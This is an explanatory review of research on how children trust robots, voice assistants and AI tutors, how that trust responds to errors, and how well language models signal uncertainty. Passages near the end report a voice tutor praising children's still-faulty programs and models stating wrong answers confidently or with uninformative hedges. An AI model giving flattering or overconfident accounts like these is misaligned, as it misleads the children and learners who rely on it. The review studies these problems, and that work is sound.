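Other researchers have made children choose between a machine and a person. In an experiment by Baumann and colleagues (2023), the robot NAO and a young woman took turns naming familiar objects. NAO was always right, while the woman called a car a book, a ball a shoe and a cup a dog (The New Daily, 2023). The two then gave different nonsense names to things like the top of a turkey baster. Five-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot, but three-year-olds had no preference. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) reports similar results when the researchers used a truck-shaped robot.

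Some evidence suggests that the three-year-olds did notice who was accurate. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), a conference presentation, reports two studies in which the informants didn't speak. Three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but still hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent person, whereas five-year-olds went with the accurate robot. The younger children seem to have given the person some credit just for being a person. This fits the earlier finding that three-year-olds don't reliably choose knowledge over an appealing manner when both speakers are human.

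Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) got a different result in an online study in which 111 children aged three to six watched videos of a robot and a human naming objects. When only one had been reliable, the children preferred it, whether it was the robot or the human. When both had been reliable, they leaned towards the robot. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that this preference for the robot was stronger among the younger children, and that the older ones leaned more towards the human, especially when the human had been reliable.

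These results conflict less than they seem to. When both informants have been right, a child can't use accuracy to choose between them, so even a mild attraction to robots could determine the choice. The children in Stower and colleagues' study also tended to favour the robot as a friend and as someone to tell a secret to, which suggests that they liked it. In Goldman and colleagues' studies, a child had to reject a person to side with the robot, and a three-year-old might be reluctant to do that even if they found robots exciting.

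Children may also lose trust in people and machines for different reasons. In Stower and colleagues' study, they tended to think that the unreliable human, but not the unreliable robot, was doing things on purpose. Under the Bayesian account of trust, they may have judged the person to be less helpful but the robot to be only less knowledgeable. Children might therefore still feel goodwill towards a tutor they see as well-meaning after it makes an error, even if they doubt its next answer.

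Even three-year-olds can act on an adult's explicit warning that an informant is unreliable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, had a woman and a Xiaomi smart speaker answer questions in pre-recorded videos. In one experiment, with 90 children aged three to five, the experimenter told each child which of the two would give wrong answers, and the child then watched that one misname three familiar things. All three age groups preferred to ask the accurate informant and to use its answers, whether it was the woman or the speaker. The three-year-olds were less consistent than the older children only when the experimenter asked whom they trusted. The warning made this an easier test than most, but the result suggests that a teacher could help young children by telling them plainly when an AI tutor is unreliable.

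### Why older children turn to devices for facts

In another experiment by Li and colleagues, 90 children aged four to six chose between the woman and the smart speaker with no evidence of how accurate either was. Six-year-olds were more willing than four- and five-year-olds to ask the speaker and to accept its answer. Thirty adults favoured the speaker even more, so the older children may have been moving towards the view of the adults around them.

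The shift continues into the early school years, but only for some subjects. *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) compared American four- and five-year-olds with seven- and eight-year-olds in two studies of 80 children each. The older children were more inclined to ask and believe the voice assistant about facts, but also more inclined to ask and believe a human about personal matters, such as information about the experimenter, who was the human informant's friend. A greater fondness for technology wouldn't explain both differences.

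In *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025) also asked 164 seven- to ten-year-olds about Google search. All the children tended to prefer Google to a person for questions about past events. For current events, such as sports scores or breaking news, trust in Google rose with age. The children were more doubtful that anyone could predict the future, though they still favored Google. They usually explained their preference by saying that Google can draw on a wide range of information.

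A search engine's stored information is a sensible reason to trust it on past sports scores, but a weak reason to trust it on next year's results, which nobody has stored. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), Girouard and Gelman summarise their research with thousands of children. They report that by age seven, children often prefer technological sources to peers, teachers and other adults for science facts, current events and even predictions. They also find that children know little about how these devices work.

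Familiarity with devices doesn't seem to explain the shift. In Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch's 2022 study, children with a voice assistant at home did not differ in their preferences from other children. Preferences were also unrelated to how much children thought each informant could know, which is puzzling if they were choosing the better-informed source. Perhaps they had picked up a rule of thumb from their families, such as "ask Alexa about facts", without thinking much about why it works.

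In Stower and colleagues' videos, by contrast, older children leaned more towards the human. The type of machine may explain this, since adults use smart speakers and search engines to look things up, while a robot that names toys has no such reputation. Subject matter is a less likely explanation, because Li and colleagues' six-year-olds favoured the smart speaker even when learning names for made-up objects. However, the samples came from different countries, and no experiment has compared all these devices directly.

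### Health questions and the choice of rival

Whether children prefer a machine also depends on which person it is compared with. In Uppsala, children preferred ChatGPT to their own parents on facts, although they might be expected to favour a parent on nearly everything. In a University of Michigan study, children preferred people to the chatbot. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health, giving them two options at a time from a doctor, a "grownup" and an AI chatbot.

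| Pair | Preferred choice | Share of children |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and chatbot | Doctor | 98% |
| Doctor and grownup | Doctor | 96% |
| Grownup and chatbot | Grownup | 60% |

Murugavel and Girouard conclude that children prefer humans to chatbots for health questions. However, children chose a doctor over another human almost as often as they chose a doctor over a chatbot, so they probably cared more about whether the source was an expert than whether it was human. When the choice was between a grownup and a chatbot, two in five chose the chatbot. When children explained their choice between these two, 38% mentioned how credible the source was, 29% gave beliefs about technology, and 19% mentioned their relationship or comfort with a person.

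The difference from Uppsala also has to do with the subject. A question about a child's own health is partly personal, and an adult who knows her may remember that she had the same rash last summer or gets stomach aches before tests. Children in Uppsala also preferred to take questions about themselves to someone who knew them.

Children can't always ask the person they would prefer. A doctor is rarely available at ten in the evening, and a teenager may not want to tell a parent about the problem. *Who's Raising Our Children* (Leaver, 2026) reports that in the eSafety survey of Australian 10- to 17-year-olds, 33% of those who used AI for personal or social reasons had asked it about physical health and 20% about mental health. Even a child who would choose a doctor 98% of the time may ask a chatbot when nobody else is available.

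### Older devices and current chatbots

Studies may disagree partly because the machines have changed. Li and Yow's robot followed a fixed routine in 2017 and 2018, and the smart speaker in Li and colleagues' experiments was a recording, so neither could hold a conversation. In Uppsala, by contrast, ChatGPT's voice mode chatted freely with each child before the choices began.

This could help explain the results for social questions. Li and colleagues asked some children about the customs of an imaginary people, such as what to wear to their festival. Children were slightly less willing to ask the smart speaker about customs than about the names of objects, which suggests they thought of social life as more of a human subject. Children in Uppsala were as willing to ask ChatGPT about people as about facts. A child who has just had a friendly conversation with a machine may find it natural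 to ask it about a friend's mood.

The children in Uppsala were also older on average, and interpreting a stare is a different task from learning an invented custom. None of these experiments gave children both an old device and a new one, so the effect of better conversation is still a guess. If the effect is real, the older studies underestimate how widely children are willing to consult an AI tutor.

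Li and Yow's team also suggests that children who have had little contact with robots may see them as less trustworthy than people, and that more contact could lead children to see smart machines as reliable, according to Asia Research News. Their data are now eight or nine years old, and today's three-year-olds may already see machines differently. But children's trust was not linked to having a voice assistant at home, which counts against a simple effect of exposure.

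### Asking a machine and believing it

Astor and colleagues measured whom children asked, but a child can enjoy asking a machine without believing its answers. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues tested preference and belief separately in *Children prefer to learn from smart devices* (2021). They showed 30 American five- and six-year-olds pictures of three obscure animals, such as an okapi. For each animal, the experimenter asked whether the child would rather learn where it lived from an Amazon Echo or from a woman called Sami. Both then gave answers, which always differed, and the child said which she thought was right.

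The children clearly preferred to ask the Echo, but showed no significant preference for its answers. Wojcik and colleagues conclude that the children may have liked using the device without trusting it more. They also note that Sami was in the room, so some children may have sided with her to be polite.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical child had about a 70% chance of asking the Echo and a 60% chance of believing it. With 30 children and three animals each, the study was too small to reliably distinguish 60% from an even split, so the children may have trusted the Echo somewhat more than Sami. The answers also weren't equally plausible. The Echo correctly placed tarsiers in the Philippines and Asia, while Sami placed them in Alaska and Antarctica. A six-year-old who knows about penguins and snow might doubt Sami's answers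 no matter who gave them.

Li and colleagues' larger experiment with the smart speaker also measured separately whether children asked the speaker and whether they believed it. Both were more common among the six-year-olds. The topic affected whom the children asked, but after hearing both sources' answers, they believed the speaker about equally on customs and on objects. A child's sense of which questions suit a machine may therefore guide her choice of source but do little to protect her from a wrong answer.

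In two studies of voice assistants by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, older children were more inclined to ask the device about facts and to believe what it said. Li and colleagues criticise the methods, however. In the study of belief, the human and the device gave identical answers and children judged each one, so a child who tends to say yes would seem to trust both. In the study of asking, neither the human nor the device gave any answers. Still, children who accepted a statement were more likely to remember it later, so belief may affect what they learn as well as what they tell an experimenter.

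There is less evidence on whether older children believe what current chatbots tell them. Sneller and Girouard-Hallam (2025), in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, planned to have 216 children aged 7 to 14 judge the reliability of answers about health, which would test belief more directly than asking whom they would consult. Surveys measure belief less directly. In Britain, the online-safety charity Internet Matters found that 40% of children who had used AI chatbots had no concerns about following their advice, and another 36% weren't sure whether they should be concerned. A child with no general concerns may still reject a particular piece of advice, but these children seem unlikely to check much of what they read.

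In Wojcik and colleagues' experiment, every child heard the woman's answer, even after choosing to ask the Echo. A child alone with an AI tutor doesn't get a second opinion, so the choice of whom to ask may matter more at home.

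## What happens to children's trust when a machine makes mistakes?

Children aged four to seven tend to forgive a robot's first mistake but stop following it after the second, at least when somebody tells them each time that it was wrong. An AI tutor's mistakes are harder to notice because they read just like its correct answers, and usually nobody points them out. The sharp loss of trust that researchers see in experiments may therefore seldom happen at home.

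### Four right answers, then four wrong ones

*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) measured trust in a machine one answer at a time. Each of 168 American children aged four to seven played an online word game with a partner, either the robot NAO or a young woman, shown in recorded videos. The child saw an unfamiliar object and three made-up names, heard which name the partner thought was right, and then chose one. A bell or buzzer sounded, and the experimenter said whether the child and the partner had been right.

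Each partner was right about the first four objects and wrong about the last four. After each wrong answer, some partners admitted the error ("oops I made a mistake"), some admitted it and apologized ("I am so sorry"), and others taunted the child ("ha ha I told you the wrong one").

For the first object, about 61% of the children chose the name their partner gave, whether the partner was the robot or the woman. A child who ignored the partner would have chosen that name a third of the time, since there were three options. The children therefore started out trusting an unfamiliar robot as much as an unfamiliar person. Their trust rose once the partner had been right twice. They learned that the partner was wrong about the fifth object only after choosing a name for it, so an error could not affect their choices until the sixth.

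| Object | Errors seen so far | Children who chose the partner's name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 61–62% |
| 6 | 1 | 57–68% |
| 7 | 2 | 25–43% (taunting woman: 7%) |
| 8 | 3 | 18–25% (taunting woman: 11%) |

For the last three objects, the ranges cover groups of 28 children who had different partners and heard different reactions. Most children still followed the partner after one error, but after two errors, children overall did so no more often than chance.

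Older children trusted their partners less throughout the game, even while the partners were still right. They also reacted more quickly to an error. After a partner made one mistake and admitted it without apologising, older children's odds of following it again were about a third of younger children's. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that school-age children take word games more seriously because adults have begun to assess their learning.

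However, scepticism doesn't keep growing with age. When 168 adults played the same game, 75–96% still followed the partner after one error and 32–46% after three. They lost less trust than the six- and seven-year-olds did. The adults may have known from experience that a few wrong answers don't make a source useless. Parents may therefore be no quicker than children to give up on a faulty machine.

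### What children may infer from a second error

If the children had only counted right and wrong answers, their trust should have fallen much more slowly. In the Beta calculation from the two-speaker experiments, a mildly optimistic child would give the partner a 0.75 chance of being right after four right answers and one wrong one. That chance would fall to 0.67 after the second error and 0.60 after the third. Even then, the name the partner gave would be the best choice, because the other two would each have only a 0.20 chance of being right.

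Perhaps the children thought that something about the partner had changed. To use invented numbers, suppose a child believes that a working partner is right 90% of the time, that a faulty one is right 10% of the time, and that there is a 10% chance the partner has become faulty by the fifth object.

- After one error, a fault is as likely as not, because 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. The partner's expected accuracy is 0.50.
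- After two errors, a fault is nine times as likely as no fault, and the expected accuracy is 0.18.

Guessing without the partner's help would succeed a third of the time. This child should therefore keep following the partner after one error and stop after two, which is roughly what the children did. A child who dropped any strategy as soon as it failed would have stopped after the first error. But children who gave much more weight to recent answers than to old ones could have behaved similarly, so we can't tell from their choices alone how they were reasoning.

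After the game, the experimenter asked the children why the partner had given wrong answers. Their explanations included "it's broken", "the game got trickier" and "he tried to trick me". These fit the idea that the children noticed a change, but the experimenter's question had already told them that the partner was right at first and wrong later.

### Taunts and apologies

The children also cared whether an error was deliberate. After two errors, they were less likely to follow a taunting partner than one that had admitted a mistake or apologised. Only two of the 28 children with the taunting woman still chose the name she suggested. This makes sense, because someone who wants you to lose will probably suggest the wrong name. Adults also recognised the malice, but it had little effect on whom they followed.

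A commercial tutor is quite likely to apologise to a child and unlikely to taunt one. Among six- and seven-year-olds, the odds of following the apologetic robot were 3.34 times those of following the apologetic woman. If 30% had followed the woman, for example, about 59% would have followed the robot. The estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 10.20) and comes from an analysis that Flanagan and colleagues had not planned in advance.

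Flanagan and colleagues think older children may hear a person's apology as mere politeness, but take a robot's as sincere because they don't expect a machine to apologise. If so, the effect may be weaker for children who use chatbots that often apologise. They also describe earlier research in which five- and six-year-olds were less forgiving of a person who kept giving the same apology for the same offence.

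An apology can also preserve trust that the machine hasn't earned. The robot that said sorry went on to give another wrong answer every time, so the children who kept following it were worse off. A tutor would help more by saying which statement was wrong and correcting it, because the child could then correct her own belief too. Admitting the mistake this way may do little damage to the tutor's reputation. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students thought less of a tutor when they noticed a mistake, but they usually explained it away or played it down, especially if the tutor acknowledged and corrected it.

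### Regaining trust

Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, studied what happens when a partner starts giving right answers again, which the partner in the word game never did. They tested 94 Italian children aged three, five, seven and nine, who each played once with the robot NAO and once with an adult. A doll was hidden under one of two boxes, and the partner guessed which one before the child did. The partner guessed correctly until the child had followed it three times in a row, then incorrectly until the child had gone against it three times in a row, and then correctly again. Each phase could last up to ten rounds.

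Children started following the partner again, but on average they took about 1.2 rounds longer than they had the first time. They lost and regained trust in the robot and the adult in much the same way. Three-year-olds were the most willing to follow either partner. When Di Dio and colleagues controlled for how well children understood that other people can hold false beliefs, three-year-olds tended to trust the human more, and seven-year-olds the robot.

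This game is a weak test of trust in someone's knowledge, because the partner couldn't see the doll either and was only guessing. Children who understood false beliefs tended to follow its guesses less, perhaps because they realised this. But the order of events resembles that of lessons with an AI tutor, where an occasional mistake is usually followed by many correct answers. A child's trust would probably have time to recover from one error before she noticed the next.

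### Errors that nobody announces

Researchers sometimes describe trust in AI as brittle. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, say that it collapses rapidly after errors, but they gave university students hypothetical scenarios and didn't test the effect of errors. An error can lower someone's trust only if they notice it. In the word game, a red arrow and the experimenter both drew attention to each error.

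Suppose that 3% of an AI tutor's answers are wrong and that a child notices one error in five. The chance that any given answer contains an error she notices is 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, or about one in 167. If she asks ten questions a day, she will notice an error roughly every 17 days. In 167 answers, the tutor will be wrong about five times, and she will accept about four of those errors. The tutor will seem to her to be 99.4% accurate, when it is actually 97% accurate.

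Children in the word game stopped following their partner after two errors in a row. If the tutor's errors are independent, the chance that a child will notice errors in two consecutive answers is 0.006 × 0.006, or about one in 28,000. Real errors probably cluster in difficult topics, which would make such runs more common. Even so, a child who would quickly give up on a broken robot may never notice enough errors in a row to suspect the tutor.

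The 3% error rate is only an assumption, and real rates depend on the tutor and the task. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that a language model gave on a mock statistics exam. Almost 7% contained errors, even though instructors had given the model the correct answers. At that rate, a child who noticed one error in five would notice one about every 72 answers.

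*Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) found a much higher error rate in a voice tutor. In December 2025, 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 talked to a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 that could see their screens as they learned to program in Scratch, in which children build programs from coloured blocks. Of its 1,170 replies about the tasks, 17% contained a central factual error. The tutor had to read a moving screen and understand children's speech in a classroom, which is harder than answering a written history question, and newer models may do better. At a 17% error rate, a child who noticed one error in five would notice one about every 29 replies.

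A more accurate tutor would make fewer errors, both those the child notices and those she misses. But if she still notices only one in five, she will accept four errors for each one she catches.

### Can pupils spot a chatbot's mistakes?

Children can spot errors in subjects they know. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 primary pupils in Years 3 to 5 work with a robot that used ChatGPT. Most could tell its right maths answers from its wrong ones, regardless of year group. Pupils who answered the maths questions correctly themselves were better at this. The one-in-five figure is therefore too pessimistic for some lessons, though not necessarily for topics that are new to the child.

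It also helps if an error is visible. In *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 21 children aged 6 to 11 worked on puzzles in which they had to find the rule for changing a grid of coloured squares. They then watched an AI model attempt the same puzzles. Even those who couldn't yet read fluently quickly saw when its grid was wrong.

Errors in prose are harder to spot. Dangol and colleagues describe earlier research in which middle-school pupils found an inaccurate ChatGPT answer convincing because it was neatly organised. In another case, children accepted a wrong multiplication because its steps looked logical. Dangol and colleagues also recount a lesson in which eighth-graders copied down an AI-generated claim that the prophet Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts. Many of them must have known enough to find this odd, so background knowledge helps only if a child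 stops to use it.

Studies of older learners give some idea of how often people catch errors, but we can't infer the rate for a ten-year-old from them. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 and 19. Each saw eight maths puzzles from a competition category for seventh- and eighth-graders, along with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of which were wrong. The pupils adopted 52% of the wrong suggestions and 72% of the right ones, so they could tell them apart, but not very well.

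The pupils rejected wrong suggestions 69 times but then found the correct answer in only 22 of those cases, about a third. So a pupil who catches a tutor's mistake may still need someone else to explain the topic.

Learners notice fewer errors when they have to look for them while studying. Tiffany Li's team at Stevens Institute of Technology built a statistics chatbot and planted factual errors in its answers. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 college students and adult learners could check a textbook and the internet, and could earn a small bonus for reporting problems, but they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who received wrong information got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors.

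*Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots?* (Li et al., 2025) reports that many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is little help to beginners, who may not know enough to notice a conflict. It also reports that undetected errors harmed learners' confidence in their own ability. A learner who fails a problem because the tutor misled her may well blame herself.

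In *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, Dang and Nguyen found a similar detection rate among 211 second-year students at a British business school, 20% of whom identified a false AI answer in an assessment. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that university students notice errors they can easily check, such as invented references, but argues that they miss flawed reasoning unless they know the subject well. Longer answers may also make errors harder to notice, since learners in *Supporting learners' use of imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* were better at detecting logical errors when the chatbot wrote less.

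Given these results, one in five is a reasonable guess for unfamiliar material, but it isn't a measured rate for children. Many pupils know they have a problem. In an Oxford University Press survey reported by TechRound, 32% of 13- to 18-year-olds said they couldn't tell whether AI-generated content was true. Such doubts might make a pupil check more often, but they don't help her work out which answer is wrong.

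### Noticing a mistake without correcting it

Children may also notice that an AI has made a mistake and carry on anyway. In *I Said Knight, Not Night!* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), 71 American children aged four to eight made up stories with either a person or a smart speaker running GPT-4. The researchers counted breakdowns in the conversation, such as misheard words, and the children's attempts to repair them.

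| | With the AI | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns | 105 | 74 |
| Repair attempts | 45 | 58 |
| Repair attempts that went along with the mistake | 20% | 0% |

Children tried to repair fewer than half of the breakdowns in conversation with the AI, but more than three-quarters of those with a person. Sometimes their "repair" was just to accept the mistake. One child said "perhaps", which the AI misheard as "a hat". When it asked what colour the hat was, the child smiled awkwardly and said "yellow".

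Going along with a yellow hat does no harm in a made-up story and may even be a sensible way to keep the game moving. With a tutor, the same habit could leave a child with an answer to a question she didn't ask. The study can't show how often that happens, because it dealt with misunderstandings rather than false facts. Just over half of the children's repair attempts with the AI were requests for clarification, so they weren't simply passive. Li and colleagues suggest that children's expectations of what an AI can do affect how they respond, but hadn't yet tested why some children went along with its mistakes.

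The pupils in Jacobs and colleagues' programming lessons rarely challenged their tutor. Only 4.4% of the things they said to it were corrections, and these included complaints about its tone or pace. The most common thing they said was "yes". The tutor missed the mistake in 61.5% of 603 replies where the pupil's program contained one, and it sometimes praised work that was still wrong.

These pupils had unusually good reasons to doubt the tutor. They had watched a video explaining that it could be wrong, their teacher had encouraged them to question doubtful answers, and a faulty Scratch program visibly goes wrong when it runs. Yet nine of the 23 said afterwards that they trusted the tutor's answers to always be correct, and only seven said they had noticed it making mistakes or talking nonsense. Some may have blamed themselves or the program when the cat on the screen didn't walk in a square.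 One child did see the problem, but complained to somebody else in the room that the tutor replied with praise when told the program wasn't working.

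## Do children believe a speaker who sounds certain?

A pupil who can't tell from the content of an answer that an AI tutor is wrong might still suspect a mistake if the tutor sounds unsure. This would work only if the tutor sounded unsure mainly when it was likely to be wrong, and if children understood what that uncertainty meant. Children learn this gradually, from about age four to some point after eight. Language models, however, state most of their wrong answers as confidently as their right ones.

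### Confidence against a record of mistakes

In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (2014), Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch showed 96 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women talking about animals. One woman sounded sure of herself ("Oh, I know!") and looked satisfied. The other said "I guess", shrugged and looked puzzled.

Half of the children knew nothing else about the women. When the two women disagreed about an unfamiliar animal, such as whether a fish was a lanternfish or a paddlefish, these children sided with the confident woman 58.8% of the time, slightly above chance. When asked who was smarter, 37 of the 48 chose her.

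The other half first heard both women talk about four familiar animals. The confident woman was always wrong, saying for example that whales live in the ground, and the hesitant one was always right. These children then sided with the confident woman only 40.5% of the time. The younger ones, up to five years and one month, did so 49% of the time, and the older ones 32%.

Poor memory probably doesn't explain the age difference. Most of the children could say afterwards which woman had been right, and those who couldn't were spread fairly evenly across the two age groups. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues suggest that the younger children may not have known that past accuracy is the better guide, or may have known it but found the confident manner hard to ignore.

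A five-year-old can therefore resist a confident speaker whom she has heard say false things about whales. But a pupil who asks an AI tutor about an unfamiliar topic may never have noticed it make a mistake, so she is more like the children who could judge the women only by their manner.

### The witness who knew when she was guessing

A well-calibrated speaker is confident when right and hesitant when likely to be wrong, so a listener can use the speaker's confidence to judge how far to trust each claim. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011) tested whether five- and six-year-olds and adults notice how well a speaker is calibrated.

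In one of their stories, somebody hits a ball through a window, and two witnesses describe it. The first claims to know that it was sunny, that the ball was red and that Tyler did it. The second claims to know that it was sunny and that Kenny did it, but says only that the ball was "maybe" blue. At first, both children and adults tended to believe the first witness, who was sure of everything. They then learned that it had been sunny but that the ball was white.

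Each witness had been right once and wrong once. The first had said "I know" both times, while the second had said it only when right. Adults switched to believing the second witness, but the children kept believing the first. Adults who had to do another task at the same time also failed to consider how well each witness's confidence matched their accuracy, so doing this seems to take some mental effort.

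Other experiments with adults support this account. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about it. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people take confidence as a sign of knowledge until they see evidence of how well a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy.

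### When children start to notice unjustified confidence

Children may notice at a younger age that a speaker's confidence doesn't match what the speaker knows if the evidence is easier to follow. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) reports three experiments with 662 children aged 3 to 12. Most four-year-olds understand that somebody who has looked inside a box knows what it contains, and the experiments relied on this principle.

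In one experiment, 84 children aged four to eight watched two women confidently name the contents of four boxes, although only one of the women had looked inside. Both women then saw pictures of unusual animals and confidently disagreed about their names. About 58% of the time, the children preferred the woman who had looked inside the boxes, and 73% of them called her smarter. Even the four-year-olds did better than chance.

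In another experiment, with 76 children aged five to eight, both women hesitated, but only one had a good reason, which was that she hadn't looked. The children showed no preference between the women when learning new names, and neither the five- and six-year-olds nor the seven- and eight-year-olds reliably called the woman with the good reason smarter. Children seem to learn to distrust unjustified confidence years before they learn to value justified doubt. But Birch and colleagues urge caution, partly because a lack of preference is weak evidence that children don't understand something. The woman who had looked might also have hesitated because the picture was unclear.

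Birch and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kominsky and colleagues with a similar result. Children aged 5 to 10 heard one person give an exact number of leaves on all the trees in the world and another say that the question couldn't be answered precisely. Only children older than nine tended to call the second person the better expert. A younger child might also be more impressed by an AI tutor that confidently names a single cause of a war than by one that explains why historians still disagree.

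The children in Tenney and colleagues' study had a harder task than those who watched the boxes. They heard one overconfident claim instead of four, and learned that it was wrong only afterwards, so they had to remember how sure the witness had sounded. Pupils with an AI tutor are probably closer to this situation. A pupil may find out on Thursday that Monday's answer was wrong, and by then she may have forgotten whether the tutor said "definitely" or "probably".

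A child also can't see whether the tutor has checked what it tells her. In early trials of their first experiment, Birch and colleagues found that children made up excuses for a woman who was confident without having looked in the box, such as that she must have peeked earlier. A child could easily excuse a chatbot in a similar way, by supposing that it has looked everything up.

More recent work also suggests that preschoolers have trouble with calibration, or how well a speaker's certainty matches their accuracy. *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) used a machine that played music when certain blocks touched it. Two people recommended the same block, one saying she was sure and the other that she was guessing. The block failed all six times. Each person then said she was sure about a different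 block from a new pair. Adults favoured the person who had admitted to guessing, at odds of about 2.35 to 1. The 49 four-year-olds who took this test split about evenly.

Gelpí and colleagues compared these choices with a Bayesian model that separates how much a person knows from how accurately she judges her own knowledge. Adults' choices generally fit best when the model included both. In an earlier, similar experiment, four-year-olds' choices fit better when the model included only how much the person knows. But in the newer test, the simplest version, which included neither, fit the four-year-olds' choices best, so these comparisons reveal little about exactly how young children reason.

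Dolan (2025), in *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8, study suggests*, reports that by about age eight, children may also settle on a middle position between two people who disagree but seem equally sure. This is often sensible for matters of opinion, but it could mislead a pupil about facts. If a tutor confidently says the First World War began in 1912 and a teacher confidently says 1914, the pupil might settle on 1913, which is also wrong.

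### Confidence as a passing state

If a tutor admits to being unsure about one thing, a child might decide that it is generally ignorant. Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?*, found little sign of this in four- and five-year-olds. In their first experiment, 51 children watched two women name hidden pictures, one confidently and one hesitantly. The women then named unfamiliar objects, keeping the same manner for some children and swapping for others.

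On average, the children followed whichever woman was confident at that moment in 3.65 of 5 trials. Whether she had been confident earlier made no clear difference. In another experiment, with 41 children, the experimenter read out the women's written answers in a neutral voice. These children chose the previously confident woman's answer about half the time, even though most remembered who had been confident.

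Two- and three-year-olds mostly showed no preference for the confident woman. Juteau and colleagues suspect the task was too demanding, since many of these children just repeated the last word they had heard.

This is reassuring for parents and teachers, because they can honestly say "I don't know" without necessarily losing a four-year-old's trust. If it also applies to AI tutors, it is a concern too, because a general warning at the start of a session that the tutor can make mistakes may do little to weaken a child's trust in a confident answer ten minutes later.

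All these children were judging people, and most could see faces and hear voices. A text-only tutor can't add a shrug or puzzled look to "I think", so young children may more easily miss its expressions of uncertainty.

### How language models express certainty

A person usually says "I'm sure" after at least briefly considering whether she is, but a language model predicts "definitely" like any other word. Its training may also reward guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) summarises Kalai and colleagues' point that many tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points more on average than "I don't know".

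In May 2026, Sadi and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five openly available models, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

The wording therefore helped only slightly in telling wrong answers from right ones. If you picked one of each at random and guessed that the more doubtful-sounding one was wrong, tossing a coin when they sounded equally doubtful, you would be right about 56% of the time.

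Only 2.1% of all the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". Most of the other unhedged errors were plain statements or included milder qualifications such as "likely", which the raters didn't count as hedges. The questions were also fairly hard for the models, and the researchers had told them to answer concisely, which may have reduced hedging.

The incomplete questions may be more relevant to children, who often leave out things a listener needs to know. For example, "Of which tribe was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered, they said what they were assuming, or that something was missing, only 5.7% of the time.

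Even if a tutor's hedges don't match its accuracy, a pupil could perhaps learn what its "probably" means, as people do with a cautious friend. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use such words consistently. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 datasets and collected several answers to each question. They counted a model as confident in a statement if its other answers seldom contradicted it. This measures whether a model's answers agree with each other, which they can do even when they are wrong.

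Liu and Cohan then used each hedging phrase to predict how confident the model was. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by about 11 percentage points on average within one kind of task, but by 26 points when the researchers applied a phrase's meaning in one kind of task to another. A pupil who worked out what "probably" meant in a tutor's maths answers might therefore misread it in history. The researchers also found that different phrases often stood for similar levels of confidence.

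Newer models may express their uncertainty more accurately, and developers can train models to do so. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a training method by Eikema and colleagues that improved how well a model's hedges matched its uncertainty. The paper also cites a finding by Jackson and colleagues that models were less likely to explain probabilities when users sounded anxious. If AI tutors do the same, a pupil worried about an exam may get less information about how certain an answer is.

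### Why hedging everything doesn't help

Making a tutor hedge more often won't help if it hedges everything, because a child who hears "it might be 1914, but I'm not certain" can't rely even on the date. A tutor that always sounds certain has the same problem. In both cases, the wording is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so a pupil can't use it to decide what to check.

Suppose four tutors each answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong. One hedges right and wrong answers at the rates Sadi and colleagues measured. Another is a well-calibrated tutor with invented rates, hedging 80% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones.

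| Tutor | Hedged answers | Share of hedged answers that are wrong | Share of unhedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 0 | – | 10% |
| Hedges everything | 1,000 | 10% | – |
| Hedges at the measured rates | 125 | 20% | 8.6% |
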